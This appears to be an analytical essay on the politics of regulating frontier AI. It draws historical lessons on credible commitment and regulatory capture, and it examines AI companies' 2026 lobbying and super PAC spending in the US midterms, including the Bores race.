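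The threat is much weaker in the case of AI. Legislators might lose their seats, and developers might face lawsuits or stricter laws elsewhere, but neither group fears losing everything. A repealable statute is also a weaker commitment than extending the vote, because the Reform Act changed who would choose later Parliaments. A threat is therefore likely to produce a law only while the public is paying attention. Aidt and Franck's finding that petitions influenced MPs is more encouraging, because constituents can apply that kind of pressure without rioting.

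Lizzeri and Persico's condition, that a majority of the powerful would gain from the change, may hold for AI. Companies that don't train frontier models can be the victims of those that do, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. Many legislators also have no developer in their district. Whether enough of them would support a safety rule depends partly on how widely developers spread their money.

### Agreeing on principles before the details

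South Africa's apartheid-era Parliament excluded the black majority. In the early 1990s, the ruling National Party was negotiating an end to white rule with the African National Congress (ANC) and other parties. The ANC and the National Party disagreed about who should write the new constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly, which it expected to dominate. The National Party wanted to settle the terms before an election, because it would be in the minority afterwards.

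They solved this by splitting the work into two stages. In December 1993 the old Parliament enacted an interim constitution that the parties had negotiated. It provided for an election in April 1994, after which the two houses of the new Parliament would sit together to write a final constitution and adopt it by a two-thirds majority. The final text had to comply with a list of principles in the interim constitution, eventually 34 of them, including an independent judiciary, protection for fundamental rights and real powers for the provinces. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the text complied before it could take effect.

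The National Party got some short-term protection too. For up to five years, any party with a fifth of the seats in the National Assembly could appoint a deputy president, and the National Party won just enough seats to do so. The ANC won nearly 63% of the vote, slightly short of the two-thirds it needed to write the constitution alone.

In September 1996 the court refused to certify the first text. It found that the text complied with most of the principles but gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had, made the bill of rights too easy to amend, and did not protect public watchdogs enough from dismissal, among other faults. The assembly revised the text in October, and the court certified it in December. The provinces still had somewhat less power than under the interim constitution, but the court no longer considered the difference substantial.

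This arrangement let each side accept a risk that it would otherwise have refused. The National Party gave up control of the final text, but it knew that the text had to stay within agreed limits. The ANC accepted those limits in exchange for an election and the leading role in writing the constitution. The National Party was also under pressure from sanctions, unrest and a weak economy, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the two-stage method. That pressure may explain why the party agreed to give up power at all, and the two stages may explain why it accepted these terms.

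A legislature could regulate AI in a similar way by agreeing on a few principles, letting another body write the detailed requirements, and having a third body reject any requirements that broke the principles. Developers might accept this more readily than a regulator with open-ended power, because the principles could also limit what the regulator may demand. They would lobby for such limits, just as the National Party bargained for its own protection.

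Reviewing a text against set principles, as South Africa did with its constitution, works only if the principles are definite enough for a text to fail them and the reviewer is independent of whoever wrote it. So far, neither condition holds in California. SB 53 lists topics for developers to cover, but developers decide what to say about them, and no outside body has to approve what they write.

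### Not knowing who will lose

People find it easier to agree on a fair rule if they don't know how it will affect them. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument about constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Someone voting on a single tax usually knows whether they will pay it, but someone choosing a rule for deciding all future taxes doesn't know when they will be in the majority and when in the minority. Even a selfish person therefore has a reason to choose a rule that works well in general. If the rule will last long enough and cover enough decisions, people can't predict how it will affect them, even without a veil of ignorance that makes them forget who they are.

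The closing of American military bases shows how a legislature can limit its own power. By the late 1980s the Pentagon wanted to close bases it no longer needed, but each base supported jobs in some member's district. A 1977 law had given members of Congress more ways to obstruct closures, and for about a decade the Pentagon closed no major base. Congress then handed the choice to a commission, first in 1988 and then in a more lasting form in 1990. Under the 1990 law, the Secretary of Defense proposed a list, an independent commission revised it, and the president accepted or returned it as a whole. The list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it, so members could not remove individual bases.

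An example with 400 districts and a plan to close 40 bases shows why both parts mattered. A district loses 100 if its base closes, and every district gains 15 from the total savings. If every district faces the same risk before anyone has seen the list, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 10 and the gain is 15, so every member should support creating the commission. Once the list appears, 360 districts gain 15 each and 40 lose a net 85 each, but the members from the 360 can still outvote the other 40.

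If members could amend the list, they could trade favours to keep their bases open. If one base stayed open, each of the other districts would lose less than 0.4, because the savings from any one closure are spread across so many districts. A member could easily offer a colleague a favour worth more than that. If all 40 members did this, no base would close. The whole-list vote prevents these trades, and members accept that vote because of the uncertainty.

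Congress let all five base-closure lists between 1988 and 2005 take effect. But members could guess which bases were vulnerable, and after several rounds they had a good idea of what they could lose. During the 2010s the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round, and Congress refused.

AI safety rules mostly don't meet Buchanan and Tullock's condition. Everyone knows which companies the California and New York statutes cover, and a legislator from San Francisco has a much better idea of where the costs will fall than a member of Congress had in 1990. It is less clear which other companies might cross a threshold in a few years, but those companies don't have the most to spend on lobbying now.

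The whole-package vote could still be useful without any uncertainty. Congress could ask a commission to propose AI safety rules and commit to a single vote on all of them. Developers would then have to defeat the whole package instead of asking friendly legislators to delete one provision at a time. It would be hard to get Congress to make that commitment when some members already know they would want to delete something.

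### Delay

People also object less to a rule if it won't affect them for a while. When Congress proposed limiting presidents to two terms in 1947, it exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. The exemption removed his reason to fight the amendment, and supporters who wanted a lasting limit on the office gave up little by granting it.

A company does not have to leave the scene for delay to help. Suppose a safety rule will cost a developer 100, and that the developer counts a loss as 20% smaller for each year it lies in the future. If the rule starts in three years, the loss it fights today is

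100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2

A developer that would have spent up to 100 to defeat the rule should now spend only up to about 51. (Dividing by 1.2 each year, another common way to discount, gives about 58.) A bill's sponsors could therefore almost halve what developers would spend to oppose it without changing what the rule eventually requires.

The drawback of delay is that the developer has three years to seek repeal. The loss also grows again as the start date approaches. It is worth 64 with two years to go, 80 with one, and the full 100 on the eve of the start date. Delay moves much of the fight from before the vote to after it. By then the sponsors may have left office, the incident that prompted the law may be forgotten, and nobody will have seen the rule do any good.

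Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of getting the rule repealed in each of the three years. The rule has only a 73% chance of starting, and the developer's expected loss falls from 51 to about 37. The public goes without protection for three years and faces a 27% chance of never getting it. But the obstacles that made the rule hard to pass also help protect it once it is enacted, because repeal has to clear the same stages as a new bill. A sunset clause, which some federal AI bills contain, removes this protection, because opponents then only have to block a renewal.

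Legislatures can pass AI rules now and have them take effect later, which is the main condition for using delay. Illinois did this with its audit requirement, which begins in 2028. The risk is that lawmakers postpone the rules before they apply, as the EU did with some of its AI Act duties.

But the calculation assumes that the cost of the rule stays at 100, and for a fast-growing company it may not. If the cost grows by 25% a year, the growth exactly cancels the discount, and delay doesn't make the rule look any less costly today. If the cost doubles every year, a rule that starts in three years looks about four times as costly today as one that starts immediately. Delay should therefore work best for rules with fairly fixed costs, such as a yearly audit, and worst for a rule that could stop a developer from releasing its main product.

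### Special bodies can be captured too

South Africa and the base closures both relied on a body other than the ordinary legislature. Elster recommended that special assemblies write constitutions for a similar reason, but a special body is an improvement only if the people with the most at stake don't control it.

In *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions*, Partlett compares 17 countries in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia that had similar institutions when communism collapsed. Some left constitution-writing mainly to the ordinary legislature, and others relied on special assemblies or referendums. He concludes that the special methods often helped leaders get around their opponents and entrench their own power, while legislatures forced rival parties to negotiate. In Belarus, for example, President Lukashenko used a referendum in 1996 to overcome resistance in parliament and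 greatly expand his power.

The comparison can't fully separate the method from the leader who chose it. A president strong enough to dominate a country may both prefer a referendum and get a constitution that suits him, in which case the referendum explains less of the result than it seems to. Partlett also left out four countries where former communist leaders controlled the outcome whatever the procedure. In one of them, Uzbekistan, the president pushed through parliament a constitution that gave him sweeping powers. Leaving it out is reasonable if that parliament had no independence, but doing so removes a case in which a legislature failed to restrain a president. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that special assemblies are always safer, but it is less convincing as a case for always using legislatures.

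The rules for choosing a special body seem to matter a lot. Partlett, in *Expanding Revision Clauses in Democratic Constitutions*, describes how President Hugo Chávez wrote the election rules for Venezuela's constituent assembly in 1999. His side won 95% of the seats with 60% of the votes, and the assembly then stripped powers from the existing legislature. In Iceland, by contrast, parliament blocked a draft constitution that a special process had produced after the 2008 financial crisis and that voters had supported in a referendum. Partlett suggests that special bodies should be able to propose a constitution but not impose one, and that ordinary bodies should need a supermajority and a public vote to adopt one.

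An AI commission would raise the same questions about who appoints it and what happens to its proposals. A president close to the industry could fill it with sympathetic members, and a legislature could ignore it if its proposals needed an ordinary vote. Unlike constitution-writers, it would also face a shortage of expertise, and many of the people who know enough about frontier models to serve on it work for a frontier developer, used to, or might want to afterwards. Barring all of them would leave the commission dependent on what developers chose to tell it.

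## How AI companies influence legislators

A safety rule for frontier developers costs a few companies a lot and gives everyone else a small benefit each. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why the smaller group tends to win such policy conflicts.

Suppose a rule would cost five developers $20 million each and be worth $1 to each of 300 million people. The public gains $300 million and the developers lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But hardly anyone will spend an afternoon writing to a senator over $1, particularly since they get the $1 if the rule passes, whether or not they wrote. A developer that defeats the rule saves $20 million, which would pay for a good lobbyist even if the other four developers did nothing.

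The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because a government can keep their competitors out. Legislators can supply such rules in return for votes and money. The blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) illustrates his idea with the US agency for offshore drilling, whose staff took meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies they were supposed to oversee.

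The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the outcome depended on who bears the burden of a rule and who benefits from it. The four types of politics he described in a 1980 book are below, with an AI example where one fits.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as AI companies and publishers do over copyright | Entrepreneurial politics: only the opponents are organised, as with frontier safety rules |
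| **Many people pay** | Client politics: only the supporters are organised, as with a tax break for data centres | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with state pensions |

Wilson used the word "entrepreneurial" because somebody has to organise the public. For example, Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 after Ralph Nader's campaign against the car makers. AI safety has campaigners too, and some companies have far more than $1 at stake because a frontier model might attack them. But the benefits of an AI rule are harder to see than those of a seat belt, because people saved by a rule that prevents a cyberattack will never find out.

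### The Grossman-Helpman condition

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put the contest into a model in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a paper about tariffs. Their politicians care about public welfare and about contributions. The number *a* is how much they value one unit of public welfare compared with one unit of contributions. In the simplest case, with one rule and one organised industry, the rule passes if

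a × (welfare gain) > industry's loss

The right side is the industry's loss because the industry would pay at most that much to stop the rule. Suppose a rule is worth 14 to the public and costs the industry 4, for a net gain of 10. Passing it is worth 10*a* to the legislature, and blocking it is worth at most 4, so the rule passes when *a* is above 0.4.

An organised group that supports the rule lowers that threshold. If the group stands to gain 2, it will offer up to 2 for the rule, which then passes when 10*a* + 2 is more than 4, or when *a* is above 0.2. If the group stands to gain more than 4, the rule passes even in a legislature that cares only about money.

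The industry also doesn't have to pay the full 4. When *a* is 0.3, the legislature values the rule at 3, so slightly more than 3 is enough to block it, and when *a* is 0.05, slightly more than 0.5 is enough. When *a* is 0.5, blocking the rule would cost 5, so the industry pays nothing and the rule passes. Small contributions could therefore mean either that the legislature cares so much about the public that blocking rules is too expensive, or that it cares so little that a small payment is enough.

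Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American trade barriers in 1999 and found that the government weighed public welfare many times more heavily than contributions. If legislators treat AI the same way, the rule in the example should pass easily. But they act on the gain they expect. If the industry convinces them that the gain is 2 instead of 10, the minimum value of *a* needed to pass the rule rises from 0.4 to 2. If they believe the rule does more harm than good, no value of *a* is high enough. Changing what legislators believe may be cheaper than paying them, and most of the channels AI companies use work at least partly by changing beliefs.

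### Lobbying

Lobbyists meet legislators and their staff to argue for or against particular policies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on interviews with AI policy experts, who described private meetings, dinners and briefings. One expert said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations also lobby, and can make one company's position look like the view of the whole industry.

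Companies that lobby the US federal government must disclose their lobbying spending every quarter. The table gives the latest available total for six of them. The April to June figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other three come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

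| Company | Federal lobbying, $ million | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.9 | July–September |
| Google | 3.57 | April–June |
| Microsoft | 2.69 | April–June |
| Nvidia | 2.15 | July–September |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | July–September |
| OpenAI | 1.53 | July–September |

Lobbying spending by the newer companies is rising quickly. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter, a record at the time according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Its quarterly spending was 50% higher by the third. The six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), or more than one for every two members of Congress. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients in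 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

(The watchdog group POGO gives a higher figure for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. In POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), their third-quarter total is about $7.5 million, while the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but that doesn't obviously explain why two sums based on the same disclosures would differ.)

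These totals are a poor guide to how hard the industry is fighting safety rules. They cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for Meta included child safety, privacy and energy. They leave out state lobbying and election spending, including spending by the industry's super PACs. Some of the spending is also defensive. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $2 million in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and its models went offline.

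The disclosures also list topics without recording which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". However, Wei and colleagues report that many companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

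AI companies spend tiny sums compared with what they stand to gain or lose. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion when it spent its $2.15 million. In the Grossman-Helpman model, a company that spends so little could have a great deal of influence or almost none.

### Supplying expertise and draft text

Legislators need help understanding the technology, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the people who can explain it often work for dominant technology companies. These people can still be helpful. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former officials who had fought cybercrime. The witnesses gave Congress useful information, mixed with points that suited their employer.

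A legislator may struggle to separate the two because the company also chooses what to leave out. Wei's interviewees mentioned OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. They also described companies that answer official questions slowly or incompletely while volunteering examples of responsible AI use.

Companies can supply the wording of a bill as well as the facts behind it. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying is often a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Congressional offices are short of time, so a lobbyist who brings research and a finished amendment lets a friendly legislator do more. This help can change the law even if it doesn't persuade anyone.

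Whom a law covers can depend on a single number. For example, raising SB 53's revenue threshold from $500 million to $1 billion would free a developer with $600 million in revenue from the heavier duties, without any legislator having to vote against AI safety. Wei's interviewees said that companies tried to raise the European Union's computing threshold for advanced models and widen an exemption for open-source ones.

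### Agenda-setting

A company can also influence which problems and solutions legislators consider. Some of Wei's interviewees said companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, or that safety comes at the expense of innovation. Others said companies steered discussions towards technical details. One compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can produce more of.

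Companies can also offer their existing practices as the natural starting point for a law. The interviewees cited the safety framework that Anthropic published in 2023 and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House that year. SB 53 later required frameworks of the kind that large developers were already publishing. It isn't clear that this was bad for the public, because a legislature that knows little about a new technology might sensibly begin with what companies have tried. Wei and colleagues also say that self-regulation can be useful. The danger is that nobody seriously considers a stricter starting point, and voting records would not reveal this because they leave out proposals that were never made.

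### Hiring from government

AI companies hire former officials, who know how a legislature works and whom to call. In the third quarter of 2025, at least three of Anthropic's four in-house lobbyists had worked in Congress, according to Legis1. Wei's interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. They also mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU AI Act.

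Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue, on average, after that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection to the senator, not only for their expertise.

The prospect of an industry job might also affect officials who are still in government. One interviewee expected the industry to be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. A staffer who wants such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with developers while drafting the bill. Some companies also pay for jobs inside government, including posts for technical staff in Congress. These advisers may improve a bill, but the former staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation.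 That could be because the advisers protect the industry, or because they notice when a strict rule won't work.

### Funding research

Legislators can consult academics instead of company experts, but many academics also depend on AI companies. Training and studying large models take more computing power than most universities can afford, so researchers often work with developers that have it. Companies also fund laboratories, professorships and conferences.

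AI companies can influence legislators through academics without anyone being dishonest. A company can look for academics who already agree with it and give them money, computing power or a place on an advisory board. The academics keep their opinions and gain a larger audience. A legislator who hears the same view from the company and from one of these academics may think that two independent sources agree, even though the company's support helped make the academic prominent enough to testify.

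### The warning that investment will leave

A company can weaken legislators' support for a rule without paying them, by telling them that it would drive jobs and investment elsewhere. In the Grossman-Helpman example, suppose legislators believe there is a 50% chance that the rule will drive away investment worth 12. The rule's expected gain falls from 10 to 4, and the level *a* must exceed for them to adopt it rises from 0.4 to 1.

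A company's warning that it will leave should work better on a state than on Congress, since moving to another state is easier than leaving the country. It should also work better against rules that apply where a company builds its models than against rules that apply wherever it sells them. A developer could escape the first kind by moving its offices, but it would have to give up customers to escape the second.

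Researchers find this kind of influence hard to observe. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list economic coercion of governments as an industry tactic, but count only explicit threats. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they thought them less relevant in the United States. But legislators who know what they could lose can be influenced without a threat. California's legislators can see how much of the state budget depends on AI investment, and may drop a proposal before any company complains.

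### What two studies of AI influence found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, before any American frontier safety statute existed, so their results serve as a baseline. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

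| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, meaning direct contact with policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Only four named donations and gifts as important, and a fifth expected them to become so. Most worried more about industry influence leading to weak rules, or none, than to excessive ones. But most also thought that industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

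The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much the channel achieved. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list may prompt them to mention things they wouldn't have thought of. The experts also disagreed about the purpose of AI regulation. They gave 14 goals, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in more than seven interviews. This makes it hard to tell when a policy has moved away from the public interest.

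Birhane and colleagues built a list of 27 mechanisms from earlier research and ten months of weekly expert meetings about AI news. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and refined the list as they went. The experts had collected 25 of the articles themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

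The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and movement between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The definitions of the mechanisms are also broad enough to include exaggerating what AI can do, breaking copyright law, and governments repeating the industry's arguments, so finding a mechanism in most articles doesn't mean that most of the policies they covered were captured. The two people who read each article initially chose the same labels for only 21 of the 100 and had no label in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but a different pair might have settled them differently.

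Neither study can show that influence changed a vote. Wei and colleagues asked people for their impressions, and Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show the effect on regulation. Comparing meetings and donations with votes wouldn't be enough either, because companies seek out legislators who already agree with them. A researcher would need to know how the same legislators would have voted without the company's efforts.

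In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters and told a randomly chosen set of the offices that these supporters were political donors. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. Because these offices were chosen at random, knowing this must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that money buys access, but the experiment didn't measure whether access changed anyone's vote.

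### Rules that suit the largest companies

Industry influence can also make rules stricter. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for bans that also enriched the bootleggers.

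In AI, safety campaigners could be the Baptists and the largest developers the bootleggers. Suppose every developer had to pay $2 million a year for an audit. That is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. The larger company might welcome the audit if it drove the smaller one out of business. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to do it too.

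However, this explanation fits current American statutes poorly. California applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the $50 million company would escape them. The idea that companies use AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of Wei's interviews, and one expert in those interviews thought it made little sense when training a model costs a billion dollars. The $2 million audit would add 0.2% to that cost. The explanation would be more convincing for a licence that every developer needed before training a model, especially if the largest developers helped decide who got one.

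A rule that helps large companies may also be good for the public. For example, bans on Sunday alcohol sales could have reduced drinking even if bootleggers profited from them.

### "Capture" as an argument against any rule

Opponents of AI regulation often warn about capture too. The think tank R Street argues that regulating AI risk could let the industry steer the rules to its advantage, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives capture as one reason not to create a central AI regulator. These concerns are reasonable, but companies can raise them for selfish reasons. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industries that complain of capture in order to stop regulation. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the companies making this accusation are sincere, and cite a study of Boston, where the claim that taxi regulation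 had been captured helped justify deregulating rides for hire.

The warning about capture also applies to having no rule. An industry powerful enough to distort a safety law may be powerful enough to prevent one, so a legislature that does nothing could be doing what the industry wants. An opponent who cites capture therefore needs to explain why the captured law would be worse than no law. It is also fair to ask whether they would support a version that fixed the problem. Someone who objects that safety rules crush small companies should be less worried by a law that exempts those companies, and if they oppose it just as strongly, capture probably wasn't their main objection.

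### What it takes to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people diagnose capture too easily, often by pointing to a policy they dislike and an industry that benefits from it. They ask for evidence of three things:

- **The public interest.** The accuser has to say what policy would serve the public, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
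- **A shift.** The actual policy has to have moved away from that one and towards what the industry wanted.
- **Action and intent.** The industry has to have sought the shift, and its efforts have to have been effective enough to plausibly cause a good part of it.

The cut in SB 53's maximum penalty, from $10 million in an earlier draft to $1 million, meets only part of this standard. The change favoured developers, and the technology industry had lobbied on the bill. But an accuser would still need to argue that $10 million was closer to the right amount, perhaps using evidence about what size of fine changes a large company's behaviour. They would also need to connect the lobbying to this cut. A company's letter asking for the lower figure, dated shortly before the amendment, would help, but it would be much weaker evidence if legislators had already decided to lower the penalty because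 of their own doubts.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the industry has distorted a regulation so badly that the public would be better off without it. Under weak capture, the industry has made the regulation worse, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Even if lobbying did get SB 53's penalty cut to $1 million, that would probably be weak capture, because the law still makes developers report critical incidents that they could otherwise keep to themselves.

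## What AI election money achieved in the 2026 US midterms

Few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 named donations as an important channel of influence. By November 2026, political groups with AI money had spent $79 million on that year's House and Senate races, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

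Most of these groups are super PACs, a type of political action committee. An individual may give a congressional candidate only $3,500 per election, and a company may give nothing. A super PAC can accept unlimited sums from both and spend them on advertisements for or against a candidate, as long as it gives candidates no money and doesn't coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

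Advertisements paid for with AI money rarely mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto super PACs mostly promised to fight the Trump administration. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) describes a library of more than 175 such advertisements, most of which don't discuss AI. A win by a candidate backed by AI money is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy.

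### Influence from money that nobody spends

Suppose a fund can afford five large campaigns, each of which would cut a legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Fifty legislators want to vote for a safety rule, and each would accept a loss of up to 3 points to do so. Anyone who supports the rule alone will certainly be targeted and lose 10 points, so nobody goes first. If all 50 supported the rule together, the fund could target only one in ten, and the average loss would be 1 point, which they would all accept. If the legislators don't coordinate, the fund can therefore block the rule without spending anything.

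Legislators also have to believe the threat, so a fund may need to show that it can defeat someone. In 2024 Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* describes the campaign as a warning to other politicians and suggests that the AI industry tried to copy it. But according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Brown ran again in 2026 and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million against him.

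### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. It has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

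Public First, which wants stricter safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former congressmen lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It too has a super PAC for each party, called "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026), but barred the use of its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That condition may matter less than it seems, because the gift can cover the nonprofit's other work and leave its other donors free to fund the super PACs.

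White says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between the networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. This complicates the pessimist's first premise, that legislators' votes follow the interests of the AI industry. Legislators can't follow the industry's money when it funds opposing sides, although they could still follow whichever side they fear more.

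Meta and Google spend separately, mostly on state elections. By August more than $20 million of AI money had gone into state races. State campaigns are usually cheaper than congressional ones, and all American frontier safety statutes are state laws, so this money may have more effect per dollar than spending on the better-known federal races.

### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, calling for independent safety testing of frontier models. The district, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary in June would effectively choose its next representative. Transformer gives the main outside spending:

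| Spender | Side | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | more than 8 |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For Bores | more than 13 |
| You Can Push Back (the crypto executive Chris Larsen) | For Bores | 3.3 |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and people linked to AI safety groups) | For Bores | 2.5 |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | at least 10 |

(Sataua puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks fits the lower figure better.)

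Bores, who wrote a safety law, lost to Lasher by about 35% to 39%, but the industry's $8 million may not have been the reason. Lasher was already the favourite and had endorsements from the governor and the district's longtime congressman, as well as Bloomberg's money. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the eve of the vote.

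Those odds don't show that the attack helped Bores either. It brought him national press coverage and much of the $19 million that AI safety groups spent on his behalf, but Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates fell back. A four-point gap is small enough that the attack advertisements could have decided the race. That can't be settled without knowing how Bores would have done if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race, in which case much of the money supporting him would probably not have been spent.

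The race is also an ambiguous warning to other legislators. Bores attracted $8 million in opposition spending because of his position on AI, but more than twice that in support. In the example of the 50 legislators, a rival fund that cancelled out each attack would remove their reason to hold back. But legislators can't count on this protection, since Public First backed only 17 candidates for Congress.

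The winner, Lasher, was not an ally of Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that he had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he said he would take his cues from neither company. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who thought it remarkable that Leading the Future didn't celebrate. It also reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his Utah state Senate race after campaigning against AI super PACs.

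The attack also led two donors to pull back. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't donate again.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the election cycle, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, according to an NDTV Profit report published while two of the races were still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Among them were Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both architects of state AI laws. Their victories show that a politician can write an AI law and still win an election.

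The worst loss for Leading the Future came in South Carolina, where Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a linked super PAC that promotes data centres, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. (NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending there at more than $4.1 million.)

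These totals are difficult to compare because they cover different things.

| Amount | Spender | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | All the AI super PACs that Tech Influence Watch follows | Spending for or against House and Senate candidates, as reported to the FEC |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Its midterm spending |
| More than $63 million | Public First | Its midterm spending, by its own count |
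| $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries only, from Sledge's analysis of FEC records |
| More than $20 million | Mostly Meta and Google | State races, up to August |

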